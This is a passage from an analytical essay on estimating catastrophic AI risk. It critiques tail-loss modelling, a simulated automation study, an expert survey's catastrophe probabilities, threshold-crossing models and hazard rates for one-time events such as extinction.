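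Suppose the borrowed losses are exponential with a mean of $1 million, ε is 2%, and the extreme losses follow a power law that starts at $1 million with α = 1. The chance that an incident costs at least $1 million is then 38%, almost all of it from the borrowed data. The chance that it costs at least $100 million is one in 5,000, and this comes almost entirely from the analyst's guess about the extreme losses. If the analyst had guessed α = 0.5, it would be one in 500.

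Perrier proposes updating the guess as AI data arrive, but this will be slow for the tail, which matters most. If 2% of incidents are extreme failures (ε = 2%), it takes about 150 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and one would reveal little about the tail exponent.

Perrier illustrates the method with a simulated delivery business that has three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The simulation compares a business with no AI, one with AI only in the warehouse, and one with AI in every stage. It links the stages with a copula, which correlates their outcomes, and a Markov chain, which moves each stage between states such as working and failed.

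| | No AI | AI in the warehouse | AI in every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: chance that the total exceeds 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Copula: mean of the worst 5% | 50 | 45 | 63 |
| Markov chain: chance that the total exceeds 100 | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Markov chain: mean of the worst 5% | 130 | 166 | 211 |

In the copula version, full automation makes bad outcomes rarer but the worst ones more severe. In the Markov version, it makes bad outcomes more common and the worst ones more severe. All the inputs are hypothetical, so neither result is evidence about real AI. The copula total appears to add a forecasting error in per cent to two lengths of time, so a negative error can cancel out a real delay. The method is reasonable, but this example mainly shows how much the answer depends on the modeller's choices.

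### Asking experts

Experts can also estimate the probability of each level of harm directly, as 272 experts from 37 countries did in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, asked them how likely each level of harm was to occur from a given risk over the next five years, and each expert divided 100 points among the five levels. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, seeing the other experts' answers and reasons before each revision. They rated only risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

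Adding up the points from the worst level downwards gives an exceedance curve. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example where a risk receives 20% for negligible harm, 30% for minor, 30% for substantial, 15% for severe and 5% for catastrophic. The risk then has a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, a 20% chance of severe harm or worse, and a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no AI-specific safeguards. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12% and the estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, but no risk fell below 5%.

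These figures don't belong on the same graph as a curve of past incidents. They are probabilities over five years, so 21.5% corresponds to a rate of about 4.8% a year if the risk is constant. They also seem to describe total harm rather than the harm from one event. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" to $100 billion because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year, which makes sense only if the threshold applies to total harm.

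Readers also cannot combine the 24 probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several overlapping categories. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but that calculation does not hold for overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring it.

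### The objection of false precision

Saeri and colleagues report the 21.5% with an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range in which the true risk probably lies. Surveying four times as many people would roughly halve the interval, even if all of them were guessing.

There are good reasons to think the average is too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that the experts were not trained forecasters, that some had volunteered, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they asked about far larger disasters, in one case with a threshold of 800 million deaths. The gap therefore doesn't measure the experts' error, though that error could be very large.

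The survey's average also hides disagreement, which was greatest over the chance of catastrophe. If 20 experts say 80% and another 80 say 5%, the mean is 20%, which none of them gave, and the median is 5%. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies acknowledge AI risks, uses the survey's medians for severe or catastrophic harm, whereas Saeri and colleagues report means for catastrophic harm alone. The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse, but severe harm can begin at around 100 deaths, while the threshold for catastrophic harm is a million.

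Saeri and colleagues reply that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. This is a fair defence of the survey, but it is inconsistent with their argument that many frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable, because that comparison requires a real probability. They also say that the results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which for a figure of 21.5% allows anything from about 2% to 100%.

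Refusing to give a number is still a judgement about probability. An insurer that leaves AI catastrophes out of its calculations has in effect set their probability to zero, and Carpenter and colleagues are right that a record of past events encourages this. Others can at least dispute an explicit estimate. We would round the experts' figure to "roughly one in five, according to this panel", show the forecasters' much lower figures beside it with their different definitions, and ask whether the decision changes between the two. If a safeguard is worth buying even at one in 1,000, the decision to buy it doesn't depend on whether the true figure is one in five.

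The comparison between the two scenarios may be more reliable than either figure alone, because the same experts answered both questions and some of their bias should cancel out. But the survey did not specify the "pragmatic" safeguards, so each expert may have imagined a different policy.

### Sudden thresholds

All of these methods assume that someone can judge the size of the next disaster, if only roughly, from experience or analogy. This assumption fails if harm stays near zero and then jumps when some condition passes a critical point. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a control parameter, which might be the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it. The loss is zero until the parameter passes a critical value, when the system moves abruptly to a harmful state.

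In the simplest version, every crossing causes the same loss, say $10 billion. The chance of losing at least $1 million then equals the chance of losing at least $10 billion, since both are the chance of crossing. Suppose the critical value is 100, and the parameter's highest value each year is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the average yearly peak is 70, the chance of crossing in a year is 0.13%. At an average of 80 it is 2.3%, and at 90 it is 16%. The risk grows more than a hundredfold as the average rises from 70 to 90, but there could easily be no losses on record during that time.

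Perrier concludes that developers should look for such parameters, monitor them and keep them well away from their critical values. This advice is sensible when someone knows the parameter and roughly what its critical value is. Perrier says that which parameter to use for AI is an open question.

The mathematics is also weaker than the paper suggests. Its theorem, that the chance of a very large loss approaches the chance of crossing the critical point, assumes that the loss becomes unlimited at that point. In the paper's worked example, harm instead grows with the square root of the distance past the critical point, so a system that has only just crossed does little damage, and large losses are much less likely than crossings. The general warning still holds, because it doesn't depend on the theorem if harm jumps by a fixed amount at the critical point, but the paper gives no evidence that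 any AI system behaves this way.

### Events that can happen only once

A rate of 0.001 a year normally means one event per 1,000 years on average. For human extinction it can't mean that, because there would be no second event to average. The rate is then a hazard: the chance that the event happens this year, given that it hasn't happened already. The useful figure is the probability that it happens by a certain date. If the hazard changes from year to year,

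P(it happens by year n) = 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ))

If an event can happen only once and has a constant hazard of 0.001 per year, the probability that it happens is 9.5% over a century and 63% over 1,000 years. The usual formula for repeatable events would instead predict an average of one event over 1,000 years.

Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. If that risk were spread evenly over 75 years, the hazard would be about 0.04% a year. If it all fell within a single decade, the hazard would be about 0.3% a year during that decade and zero afterwards. A single point on an exceedance curve can't show which case applies, but a graph of cumulative probability against the date can.

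The top level of the survey's scale for physical harm covers everything from just over a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Terminal events also distort the area under the curve. Carpenter and colleagues warn against assigning an infinite or enormous loss to one imagined disaster, because it would then outweigh every possible benefit of AI, however unlikely the disaster was. If an analyst values extinction at $10,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million annual chance of it adds $10 billion a year to the expected loss, which is more than all the losses in most companies' records. We would leave such events out of the mean and separately state their probability by a given date.

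The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a company that a single $100 million loss would bankrupt. Its yearly rate of such losses describes only the chance of the first one.
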